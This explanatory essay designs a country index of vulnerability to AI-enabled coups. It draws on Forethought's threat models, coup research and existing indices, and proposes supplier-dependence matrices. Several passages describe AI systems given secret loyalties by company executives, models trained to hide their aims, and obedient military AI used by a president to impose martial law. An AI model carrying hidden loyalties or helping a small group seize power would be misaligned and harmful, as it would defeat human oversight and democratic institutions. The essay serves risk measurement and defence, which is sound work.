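# Designing a country index of vulnerability to AI-enabled seizures of power

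## What the index would measure

A country index of vulnerability to AI-enabled seizures of power would rank states by how exposed they are to a small group using artificial intelligence to take or keep control of the government without legitimate authority. Organisations publish country scores for democracy, corruption and state fragility, and some of these scores partly overlap with what this index would measure. Corruption happens every day and coups happen in most years, but nobody has yet taken over a state with AI, so whoever builds the index has to decide what such a seizure would look like before choosing anything to measure.

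### The event and its neighbours

An AI-enabled power seizure occurs when a small group illegitimately takes or entrenches control of a state, with AI doing work that once needed the cooperation of many people. This definition excludes a party that wins a fair election with AI-written leaflets, because it gained power legitimately. It also excludes a junta that uses AI only to translate its broadcasts, because AI did not replace the cooperation the coup required.

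Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) use invented scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, because there is no real case to describe. In one, a government centralises AI development for security reasons and lets only the president and a few senior officials use the strongest hacking tools. Meanwhile, the army has replaced many of its soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

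A military coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. This definition closely follows the wording of Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who maintain a worldwide dataset of coups. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Wolfgang Kapp, whom rebel troops installed in the Chancellery in Berlin in March 1920, failed this test because he was gone within the week, after a general strike. The target must also be the sitting executive, so Powell and Thyne (2011) exclude the Argentine crisis of 1959, in which military pressure forced out President Frondizi's cabinet but Frondizi himself stayed in office.

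In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting leader illegally removes the checks on his or her own power. Peru's president Alberto Fujimori did this in April 1992, when he closed Congress and suspended the courts with the army's support. Democratic erosion happens gradually rather than in a single moment. In Hungary after 2010, Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to rewrite the constitution and the election law through a series of votes. Erosion can end in an executive coup, and AI could help a leader with either. Davidson and colleagues point out that autocrats can use the same techniques to strengthen their existing hold on power, so the index has to score dictatorships as well as democracies.

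### Why AI might remove the need for followers

Kapp had the building and some of the troops, but he could not make the country work for him. Davidson and colleagues start from that kind of limit. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. A plotter can manage without most of them. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, but somebody still had to agree to take part. If AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials, the plotter would need only the systems to obey. The new rulers could also replace strikers with AI, which would make a general strike much less effective, and in time they could replace their own allies.

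The idea of replacement on this scale rests on a rough calculation. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the largest AI company of 2030 will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for one human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched people operation for operation, that company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. The range is wide because estimates for the brain vary so much, and it is very uncertain whether AI would match people in this way.

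One of the three risk factors Davidson and colleagues name is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey their orders. Current military systems follow instructions and leave human operators to judge whether those instructions are legal. If militaries remove those operators without changing the design, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order. A war scare would make it easier to rush such systems into service.

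AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for one person. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, who could order one generation of systems to tamper with the next until compromised models reached the army. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this deception is basic and easy to discover, and that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without being noticed would have been very difficult in 2025. They expect it to become easier once AI does most AI research and few people watch the process.

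The remaining factor is exclusive access, where a handful of people hold capabilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion or political strategy that nobody else can match. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading company and government centralisation could all reduce the number of serious AI projects. Within a project, rules that keep dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff may not constrain the project's leader. Exclusive access is dangerous even in a country whose army uses no autonomous weapons, because the group could design and build its own. It also worsens the other two factors, since someone with far better AI than the auditors can hide an AI system's secret loyalty from them.

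The three likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Only military officials fit easily into the existing record of coups. Powell and Thyne define a coup as an attempt by people within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive, which excludes company executives and heads of state who stay in office. An index based on the coup record would therefore draw mostly on evidence about one of the three groups. The perpetrator also need not plan to seize power from the start. Davidson and colleagues think it most plausible that he or she begins by seeking much more modest amounts of power.

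All of this assumes AI far more capable than that of April 2025. Such systems would surpass the best human experts in the skills relevant to seizing power, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. AI has moved some way in that direction since. In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Anthropic reported in the same month that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These are the companies' own assessments, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Neither development amounts to AI replacing the people in an army or a civil service.

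The historical half of the argument, that rulers depend on cooperation, is hard to dispute. The other half is a forecast, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many powerful people would seize power if they could. The useful part for an index is the list of conditions under which one person's orders would be enough without others' cooperation.

### Vulnerability, risk and trigger

The chance that a country suffers a seizure in a given year is the product of two others:

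P(seizure) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

In this index, vulnerability means the standing conditions that would let an attempt succeed, not the probability that somebody makes one this year. Suppose one country has a 10% chance of an attempt and attempts there succeed one time in ten, while another has a 2% chance and attempts there succeed half the time. Both have a 1% risk of a seizure, but the second is much more vulnerable. In practice the two probabilities are not independent, because some leaders will try only when they see that they would win.

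The idea of scoring standing conditions comes from research on ordinary coups. *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) begins with Syria and France. Neither country had seen a successful coup for more than thirty years, so a count of recent coups would have rated them equally, yet specialists agreed that the danger was far greater in Syria. Syria's rulers were holding the danger down through measures that included patronage and rival armed forces. The literature calls this coup-proofing, which means reducing the military's ability to carry out a coup or giving it more to lose by trying.

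Belkin and Schofer therefore separate structural causes from triggers. Structural causes are deep-seated features of the political system that change slowly. Triggers, such as an officer's personal grievance, come and go, and do not produce coups where structural causes are absent. They compare structural causes to cholesterol, which raises the long-term risk of a heart attack, and triggers to the jog or shock that brings one on. Some causes fit both categories. A civil war, for example, can weaken a state for years and also set off a coup on a particular day.

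Their own index is a small example of how to build one. They collected 21 causes from earlier scholarship and set aside 7 triggers and 5 that could be either triggers or structural causes. They kept 3 of the remaining 9: weak civil society, low regime legitimacy and a successful coup within the past ten years. They put the three on a common scale and added them up for 167 states between 1960 and 2000. The quarter of country-years with the lowest scores had 7 coups or attempts, about one for every 195 country-years. The highest quarter had 198, about one for every 7 country-years.

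Two differences limit how much of this carries over. First, Belkin and Schofer's "coup risk" is the probability of an attempt, successful or not, and they say they do not explain success. They could therefore treat coup-proofing as a response to the danger and leave it out of the score. An index of vulnerability has to include it, because vulnerability depends partly on whether rival forces would stop a plotter. The second difference is more serious. Belkin and Schofer included a cause only if it had a statistically significant link with past coups, which they could test on 290 country-years with at least one coup or attempt, whereas there are no past AI-enabled seizures to test on.

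The causes of coups remain in dispute, even with plenty of cases to study. *Armies in Politics*, Arbatli's review of the research, sorts them into background and triggering causes, much as Belkin and Schofer do. But *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) counts about one hundred proposed determinants and finds that uncertainty over the right model "still looms large". An LSE student project, *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, covers 150 countries over four decades and concludes that rapid political and economic change predicts coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. That is a fair objection to using a structural score as an early warning, but a weaker one to a score meant only to describe how an attempt would fare.

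### From a concept to a number

A composite index is one number that combines many indicators which share no natural unit. An indicator is a single measured variable, such as the number of companies that supply a state's AI; a component is a group of indicators for one part of the concept. The usual manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps:

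1. Theoretical framework: define the thing to be measured and its parts.
2. Data selection: choose indicators that are sound, relevant and available for enough countries.
3. Missing data: estimate the gaps and record how reliable each estimate is.
4. Multivariate analysis: check which indicators move together and whether the pattern fits the theory.
5. Normalisation: convert the indicators to a common scale.
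6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each part counts and how to combine them.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: vary the choices and see how far scores and ranks move.
8. Back to the data: take the total apart to find what drives each country's result.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with related measures.
10. Visualisation: present the results clearly and accurately.

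The steps are in an ideal order, and a choice at one step constrains the others. The first step matters a great deal for a new subject, because, as the handbook says, "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". The handbook also criticizes indices that mix inputs with outputs, such as an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. The equivalent mistake here would be to count a purge of judges, which may be a seizure already under way, together with the weak legal protection that made the purge possible.

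The threat model implies four components, and a higher score on each means a more vulnerable country. AI centralisation is the degree to which a few people control the AI systems a state depends on. Weakness of executive constraints is how little courts, legislatures and officials limit the head of government, in law and in practice. Exposure of the security forces is how easily a small group could command, hack or bypass the people and machines that hold the state's weapons. Elite concentration is the degree to which one leader or a narrow circle already holds power, leaving few others able to object.

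Secret loyalties in AI systems fit this scheme badly because a successful one leaves no evidence that an outsider could measure. The index can measure only the conditions that would make one dangerous, such as an army buying all its AI from a single supplier.

### One number or four

Belkin and Schofer concede that regional specialists mostly already know which governments are in danger. They wanted a number because scholars who compare a hundred or more countries cannot interview a specialist about each. A government or foundation with a limited budget for AI oversight abroad is in a similar position. The OECD handbook offers another reason for a single number, quoting the view that a "bottom line" interests the media and, through them, policy makers, in a way that a long list of indicators does not.

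The same passage describes a rival school, the "non-aggregators", who would publish the separate indicators and stop there. The result is a dashboard. Their main complaint is that the weights are arbitrary, and it has unusual force where no past cases exist from which to estimate them. A total can also hide a serious failing in one component behind good scores in the rest. Three invented countries show how, with each component on a scale from 0 to 100 and the four counting equally:

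| | AI centralisation | Weakness of executive constraints | Exposure of the security forces | Elite concentration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 90 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Belmar | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Corvia | 20 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

Arden is a rich democracy with strong courts, whose government runs on one company's AI. Belmar is middling on every measure. Both score 40, although Arden has an obvious problem to fix, its dependence on that company, and Belmar has none that stands out. Scoring them equally also assumes that Arden's courts make up for its reliance on one company, which is doubtful if the danger is that AI lets someone ignore the courts.

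Publishing the four scores next to the total partly answers the complaint, and step 8 of the handbook already includes something similar. Publishing only the four scores, without a total, would not remove the need for weights. A foundation that can afford to help only one of the three countries still has to choose, and an official who compares the scores and picks Corvia has weighed them against each other without recording how.

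## Existing indices that come close

No published index appears to score countries on their vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizures. The nearest attempt is a 2026 pilot by Coleman Snell, Eilaf Mohamed, Jason Hung and Casimir Wypyski for CORDA, a student group that works on AI and democracy. The pilot was meant to score each country's current vulnerability to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse, which is a broader and slower process than a seizure of power. CORDA's call for research fellows, *CORDA Democracy Preservation Fellowship open until Monday, 30.03*, does list preventing AI-enabled coups among its topics.

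### How the CORDA pilot works

The pilot has five "drivers", which are factors that wear away democratic practice and have preceded turns to authoritarian rule in the past:

- Economic inequality: AI replaces workers, and the state comes to rely on AI for revenue instead of on taxing a broad population, much as some governments rely on oil.
- Information environment: synthetic content and finely targeted propaganda make it harder to know what is true.
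- Elite defection: AI lets a few winners accumulate capital and breaks up the arrangements through which elites used to deal with each other.
- State capacity: AI develops faster than regulators can follow, and technology companies exploit the differences between countries' rules.
- Polarisation: social media algorithms amplify outrage and strengthen filter bubbles.

Snell and his co-authors followed the OECD's guidance on composite indicators. They collected 117 indicators, 29 specific to AI and 88 on the general health of democracy, for 27 countries chosen for geographical and political variety. They set a 30% limit on missing data and filled gaps by linear interpolation only where the data seemed to be missing at random. They made the indicators comparable with min-max scaling, which places each value between the lowest and highest in the sample. The final score is the simple mean of the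 five drivers. Higher scores mean safer countries, the reverse of the scale used for Arden, Belmar and Corvia.

Denmark ranked safest with a score of 86.2, and China ranked least safe with 28.6. The top ten were all liberal democracies. Authoritarian states scored low on every driver, while hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features, did worst on economic inequality and state capacity.

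Polarisation was the weakest driver for every country in the top two thirds of the ranking, but almost never in the bottom third. This is mostly because higher-ranked countries scored well on the other drivers. Polarisation scores differed by only 32.3 points across the whole sample, against roughly 60 for each of the other drivers, so the pattern doesn't mean that democracies are more polarised than dictatorships. The indicators of polarisation were also far less consistent with each other than those of the other drivers.

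The authors then recalculated the ranking with different ways of filling gaps in the data, scaling and weighting, and it almost always held. It changed when they used a geometric mean, which lowers a country's score more for one weak driver than a simple mean does. New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th because of its relatively weak polarisation score. Polarisation is the driver with the least consistent indicators, so the fall may reflect a real weakness that the simple mean hides, or just a poor measure of polarisation. The authors say they chose the simple mean for simplicity and concede that it lets strong drivers make up for weak ones.

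### Democracy as part of the score

The authors included the 88 general indicators so that authoritarian states would score worse than democracies at the same level of AI capability. They took the idea from a conversation with a colleague, Jeba Sania, about Sania's unpublished project for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The project found that AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability in authoritarian states, because power there is already prone to concentrate.

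That may well be true, but adding democracy indicators to an average doesn't capture it. Suppose the AI indicators carry a quarter of the weight, which is roughly their share of the 117. A democracy and an autocracy both score 50 on AI, and they score 80 and 30 on everything else:

Democracy: 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 80 = 72.5

Autocracy: 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 30 = 35

The gap is 37.5 points. If both countries had perfect AI scores of 100, they would get 85 and 47.5, and the gap would still be 37.5. The autocracy's penalty is the same whether its AI is harmless or alarming. But Sania's finding implies that a given amount of AI should lower an autocracy's score more than a democracy's. An index would need some interaction between AI and institutions to show that.

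The choice also affects how much readers can learn from the ranking. The authors ask whether a country's structural conditions shape its exposure to AI-amplified backsliding, and conclude that they seem to. But three quarters of their indicators describe the health of democracy, so liberal democracies were always likely to rank at the top. An index of vulnerability to power seizures has good reason to include courts and legislatures too, though its builder can't then present the safety of countries with strong courts as a discovery. Publishing a separate total for the 29 AI indicators would show whether they change the ranking that the other 88 produce alone.

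### AI inside the executive

The state capacity driver covers whether regulators can keep up with AI companies. It doesn't cover how a government itself uses AI, a gap the authors acknowledge. They cite work by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter, and by Forethought, on how AI in the executive branch could remove the bureaucratic checks that democracy depends on, especially if the system in effect answers to the head of state. The authors found these scenarios hard to turn into indicators because so much depends on how a government deploys the system.

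This is one missing pathway among several for an index of backsliding in general, but it is close to the whole subject of an index of AI-enabled power seizures. Arden could rank near the top of CORDA despite its dependence on one company's AI, if its regulators were competent and its politics calm.

The elite driver may even raise a country's score when it should lower it. Snell and his co-authors treat a divided elite as a condition that favors backsliding, but for a plotter with obedient AI it is an obstacle, because it contains powerful people who might resist. Both views could be right if divisions among elites encourage more attempts but make each one less likely to succeed, and a vulnerability score should include only the effect on success.

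### Backsliding without AI, and AI policy without a seizure

The newer *Democratic Backsliding Risk Index (DBRI)* (Pina and Vasilescu, 2026), produced for Spain's Foundation for the Advancement of Liberty, scores 51 countries on their risk of backsliding but does not cover AI. It includes OECD and European Union members, candidates for OECD membership and a few other full democracies, so it leaves out China and most of the world's other dictatorships. Higher scores mean greater risk. Norway scores lowest, at 5.97, and Turkey highest.

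The score combines 18 indicators in five equally weighted areas. One indicator records recent coup attempts and other unconstitutional attempts to seize power. It makes up 35% of its area, and so 7% of the total. The area on institutional resilience is more useful here, because it concerns whether a country's institutions could stop someone trying to undermine democracy. Judicial independence counts for 35% of that area, other checks on the executive for 30%, electoral integrity for 20%, and media and civil society for 15%.

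Another area covers democratic decline already under way. Including it makes sense for judging whether a country will decline further, but in a measure of standing vulnerability it would mix causes with results.

Pina and Vasilescu caution that a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of breakdown. Their risk labels also need caution, because they multiply the average of the five areas by 1.5 to spread the countries out but keep the boundaries between risk levels at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Norway's average of 3.98, for example, becomes a score of 5.97. Without the multiplier, the ranking would stay the same, but Turkey and Mexico would drop from "high" risk to "moderate", and all seven "moderate" countries, including the United States, would drop to "low".

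Pina and Vasilescu do not cover AI, but the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation, has rated national AI policies and practices every year since 2021, beginning with 30 countries (CAIDP, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, 2025). The latest edition sorts 90 countries into five tiers on 12 metrics, according to *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* by CAIDP's founder, Rotenberg (2026). Four of the metrics give credit for endorsing a document, such as the OECD's AI principles or the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Others concern whether the country carries out such commitments, has an independent AI agency, makes algorithms transparent or lets the public take part in AI policy.

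These mostly measure what a government has promised and what rules it has adopted. The United States fell to the third tier after the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and withdrew from international commitments. Rotenberg has reasons to regard that as a retreat, but it is little evidence of whether a president could use military AI against Congress. A country could also sign every document on the list and still buy all its military AI from one supplier. An independent agency with the power to inspect government systems would be more relevant, if someone checked that it really had that power.

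### Models fitted to past coups

Unlike the CORDA pilot and the CAIDP index, statistical models of coup risk can be fitted to a record of events. In the LSE students' model, military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. The model missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students regard this as a limit on the model's scope, since structural conditions such as military influence cannot reveal a crisis that comes from political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. Many routes to an AI-enabled power seizure, especially one by an elected leader, could also fall outside that scope.

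The students found that stronger judicial constraints on the executive were associated with a higher risk of a coup. They suggest that where power is already concentrated, the ruling group often uses the courts as a weapon. The result is a reason not to borrow weights from coup research, because an index of AI-enabled power seizures that copied this correlation would count strong courts as a danger.

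*Breaking point* (2025), from Denmark's export and investment fund (EIFO), covers a wider set of events. It models the risk of mass protest, coup attempts, and minor and major violence against a regime, with thresholds of 25 and 1,000 battle deaths a year. It reports each risk as a percentile rank, so a country at the 90th percentile for coups may still have a small chance of one. Most African countries that had coups after 2019 ranked in the top quarter beforehand, but EIFO presented the model as new in 2025, so it probably calculated those ranks after the coups.

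A recent history of coups is one of the model's best predictors, but no country has a history of AI-enabled power seizures. The model also lacks scores for 13 countries because of missing data. These include North Korea, Eritrea and Turkmenistan, closed states whose military AI would be especially hard to study.

### Scoring the companies

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, which scores the organisations that produce AI, and sometimes their individual families of systems. It measures whether the people AI affects can influence how producers build and use it. Its four equally weighted pillars are participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. The item closest to AI centralisation gives producers credit for avoiding undue concentration of power, but only if they have gone beyond stating good intentions and put rules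 into effect, such as neutral criteria for access or limits on exclusive partnerships.

Mushkani's treatment of missing evidence is worth copying. Suppose a pillar has ten indicators and public evidence exists for six, which score a total of 4.5 out of 6. Those six average 0.75. Counting the four unknown indicators as zero gives the pillar a score of 0.45, and counting them as perfect gives 0.85. Mushkani publishes the whole range, along with the share of indicators that have evidence, and recommends using the lowest figure for safety-critical decisions.

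In the CORDA pilot, an indicator counts only for the countries that have data on it, so the equivalent result would be 0.75 with no range. The authors chose this to avoid penalising countries for gaps in the data, and acknowledge that it is related to one of their design's limitations. This problem is more serious for military AI, where a government may withhold exactly the evidence that would count against it.

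| Instrument | Event targeted | Unit | AI content | Has the event occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORDA pilot | Democratic backsliding that AI makes worse | 27 countries | 29 of 117 indicators | Backsliding has; the authors built the index for AI risks that have yet to materialise |
| Pina and Vasilescu | Serious further democratic decline | 51 countries | None | Yes |
| CAIDP | None; rates AI policy against democratic values | 90 countries in 2026 | All 12 metrics serve a rating of AI policy | Does not apply |
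| LSE | Coups | 150 countries | None reported | Yes |
| EIFO | Mass protest, anti-regime violence and coup attempts | Countries | None reported | Yes |
| Mushkani | None; rates how far affected people can shape AI | AI producers and their systems | All four pillars | Does not apply |

None of these instruments covers both seizures of power and who controls a government's AI. Much of the other data the index needs already exists. The institutional indicators that Pina and Vasilescu use could supply part of the executive constraints component, and military influence in government is an obvious candidate for the security forces component. AI centralisation has no ready-made source. Mushkani's item on concentrated power is the closest, but it describes a supplier, which may serve dozens of governments.

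## Whether the country is the right unit to score

If one AI supplier can serve dozens of governments, the country may not be the right unit to score. The index could instead score AI companies, score both companies and countries and record the dependencies between them, or score the people in each country who might seize power. Each alternative would capture something a country score misses, but would need data that are harder to get.

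### The case for countries

Plotters take over states, and armies, constitutions and courts are national. Even a company with the best AI would have to overcome a country's army before it could govern anything. The same product can also be much more dangerous in one country than in another. One president might be able to command autonomous weapons alone, while another needs the consent of the defence minister and the legislature. Far fewer people could then block a plotter in the first country, even if both governments bought identical software.

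The data are also national. Pina and Vasilescu's indicators of courts and elections, for example, are all reported by country. Figures on how far a company's board can limit its chief executive's use of AI are much harder to find.

Governments can also act on a bad score. Davidson and colleagues recommend that they buy military AI from several providers, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and make sure no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A leader who wants more power will ignore this advice, but a legislature or an opposition party could use the score to press for these measures.

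### Frontier AI comes from a few companies

Very few countries produce frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is broader than "frontier" because it includes models chosen for their citations or historical significance. OpenAI alone released 19 notable models, almost four times as many as South Korea.

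The companies also differ widely in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers, all belonging to American companies, were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI had 615,000, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's laboratory in between. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI, since its range runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

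Access to frontier AI is a poor indicator for ranking countries. Most states would get the same value because they have no frontier developer. The United States would get a single value for five companies, though the largest has nearly three times the computing power of the smallest.

Some of the most important differences are hidden inside the companies. Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of this practice "appears absent". They warned that a company could accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions, which is close to the danger of exclusive access.

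Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, looked at whether newer laws had closed the gap. They note that companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also have permission to change experimental code or start training new models. The laws treat such systems in different ways:

- The European Union's AI Act appears to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, unless the company built it solely for scientific research. Regulators receive a detailed report when a company puts a model on the market, but mainly a high-level safety framework for internal systems.
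- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of it. Neither defines "extensively", a word that helps decide when the duties begin, and neither provides for independent verification.
- A proposed federal law in the United States would let regulators request code and model weights, but it could be enforced only against systems released outside the company.

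Under all four, regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. An outside researcher with no legal powers would know even less.

Defenders of country scores usually reply that developers are still subject to national law. A country's score can therefore include how well it oversees developers' internal use of AI, and whether its courts and army could stop a company executive who tried to take over. This works well for the United States and China, although the American score would need a rule for counting state laws like California's. But a country score does little to distinguish one developer from another. If four companies had sound controls and a fifth let its chief executive use unrestricted models in secret, a single national score would hide the risk from the fifth.

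### The supplier may be abroad

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe what followed in *Sovereign by necessity?* The order covered foreigners working legally in the United States, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched them off for all its customers. Firms and officials in allied states who had been using the models got no notice. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

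An allied government with excellent courts and a well-run army could still have lost access to the models overnight. France's president warned that European governments could not build on systems that someone else might switch off.

The episode was a withdrawal of access, though, not a seizure of power. For this index, tampering is the more worrying risk of depending on a developer. If an executive built a secret loyalty into a model, every army that bought the model would get the loyalty too. Buyers can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, so the developer cannot switch them off, but a secret loyalty would come with the download.

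Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a way to measure dependence on foreign AI. They compare it to air power: a country that can buy fighter jets but cannot build them will always rely on a foreign partner. Their measure consists of two ratios, each between 0 and 1:

Compute ratio = sovereign computing power ÷ total computing power

Model ratio = sovereign frontier models ÷ total frontier models

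Clancy and Naugle would calculate the model ratio separately for each generation of models. Together, the ratios are meant to show how much of a country's power in AI comes from sources it controls. A country that uses 40 units of computing power, 10 of them its own, would have a compute ratio of 0.25. If it has access to five frontier models and built none of them, its model ratio would be 0. They call the measures notional and leave calculating them to future work.

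A high ratio would not mean a low risk of a seizure. A country whose dictator owned every data centre and commissioned all its models could score 1 on both ratios. The ratios also do not record how many suppliers provide the rest. A country with a compute ratio of 0.25 might get the other three quarters of its compute from one company or from six, and a plotter would find a single supplier much easier to exploit.

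*Sovereign AI* (2025) proposes an index that sums four weighted pillars, including data, computing infrastructure and control over models. It measures openness to foreign partners separately. That separation is sensible because a country can rely heavily on foreign AI but spread that reliance over many partners.

It is also hard to decide what counts as sovereign. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks 184 government-backed projects to strengthen domestic AI. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all infrastructure and model projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies may still depend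 on American chips. Relying on a foreign chip designer probably carries less risk of a power seizure than relying on a foreign cloud company, since the designer has less day-to-day control over a running system than the company that operates it.

A country score would capture most of this if it included the share of AI in the security forces and essential administration that comes from the largest supplier, and noted whether that supplier is foreign. This indicator would detect Arden's problem, but it would not distinguish a country that relied on a well-supervised company from one that relied on a company whose chief executive answered to nobody.

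### A seizure in a leading AI state

Davidson and colleagues argue that very rapid AI development could give one country extreme dominance over the others. A group that seized power there might then control the rest of the world. They name the United States as the current leader and China as a possible future one. This scenario depends on one country gaining an enormous lead, so it is more speculative than the worry about suppliers.

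If they are right, country scores are not independent. Suppose a small country has a 1% chance of a seizure at home over some period, and the leading AI state has a 2% chance. Suppose also that a seizure in the leading state would spread to the small country half the time. The small country's total risk is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0199, or about 2%

Half of this risk comes from abroad, and the small country could not remove that half by reforming its courts or army. Every other dependent state faces the same foreign danger at the same time, so an average of the country scores would not be a sound measure of the world's vulnerability.

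But this is a stronger argument for watching the leading states closely than for no longer scoring countries. The small country's score would still describe whether a plotter at home could succeed, which is the part of the risk its own government can change. A ranking gets the stakes wrong because it gives the United States and Belmar one row each, even if a seizure in the United States would affect everyone. The index could correct this by publishing a separate figure for how much of other countries' AI comes from each state's companies. It should keep that figure out of the vulnerability score, because having many foreign customers does not make a country easier to take over.

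### Joining countries to their suppliers

A dependence matrix is a table with a row for each country and a column for each supplier. Each cell holds the share of the country's critical AI that comes from that supplier. Here are two of the invented countries with two invented companies, Halden and Quill:

| | Halden | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Belmar | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each company gets its own score from 0 to 100 for how easily a few people could turn its systems to their own ends. Halden, whose founder controls the board, scores 70. Quill, which lets outside auditors inspect its internal models, scores 20. Multiplying each share by the supplier's score and adding along the row gives each country's inherited exposure:

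Arden: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65

Belmar: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45

If Arden swapped the two suppliers' shares, its exposure would fall to 25, but an indicator based only on the largest supplier's share would stay at 90%.

The matrix can also represent a seizure abroad. Suppose Halden has its headquarters in Arden and a small group takes over Arden's government. The group can now give Halden orders, so Halden's score rises to 100:

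Belmar: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

Belmar's exposure has gone up by 15 points, although nothing has changed in its own institutions or contracts.

The weighted average may understate Belmar's vulnerability, because half of an army's robots might be enough for a coup. If any supplier with at least 40% of the market could do decisive damage, both countries would be fully exposed to Halden and should score 70. Splitting the contract helps only if Quill's half of the systems could resist Halden's half. The shares should also count only the systems that matter in a seizure, such as drones, and leave out those that don't, such as a tax office's chatbot.

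Suppliers also have suppliers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If Halden and Quill rented from the same cloud company, Belmar's two suppliers would share a weak point, and the matrix would need another layer to show it.

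### What each design would cost

The remaining design gives each country a score for each type of perpetrator: the head of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies. Arden might get 20, 25 and 75. These average 40, the same as its existing total, but they also show that the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest danger. Arden's courts can restrain a president much more easily than they can find a secret loyalty in the army's software.

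For an index of 150 countries and 10 AI developers, the four designs compare as follows:

| Design | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country score alone | National data on institutions, forces, elites and government AI | Misses suppliers and seizures abroad |
| Country score with a supplier-dependence indicator | One more figure per country, 150 in all | Treats every supplier as equally safe |
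| Countries and developers joined by a matrix | 10 developer scores and 1,500 shares | Needs evidence from inside companies and defence ministries |
| One score per perpetrator | 450 scores, with many indicators judged separately for each perpetrator | Repeats the same foreign executives in country after country |

The supplier-dependence indicator is the easiest to add, but even its 150 figures would be hard to collect. The CNAS data list the partners in many national projects and are a reasonable place to start, but *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), also from CNAS, counts projects in only 67 countries, and 40% of those countries have just one. A new public data centre is also weak evidence of what the army has bought. Where a government keeps its contracts secret, the index's builder could use Mushkani's method and publish a range from the best case to the worst.

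Most of the matrix's 1,500 cells would probably be zero, but somebody would have to check them all. Scoring the 10 developers would be even harder. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The summaries of internal risks that California and New York require are confidential. The index's builders could score a company's published rules and its board's formal powers, but they could not confirm that executives follow the rules or obey the board.

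The perpetrator scores would depend less on secret information for heads of state and officers, since much of the information comes from the same national sources. For company leaders, they would lack evidence just as the matrix does. They would also require a separate judgement about how each court, agency or military unit would respond to each kind of perpetrator. The three perpetrators are still useful as a check when choosing indicators. If a company executive could gain secret control of the army's AI without changing the score, the indicators are incomplete.

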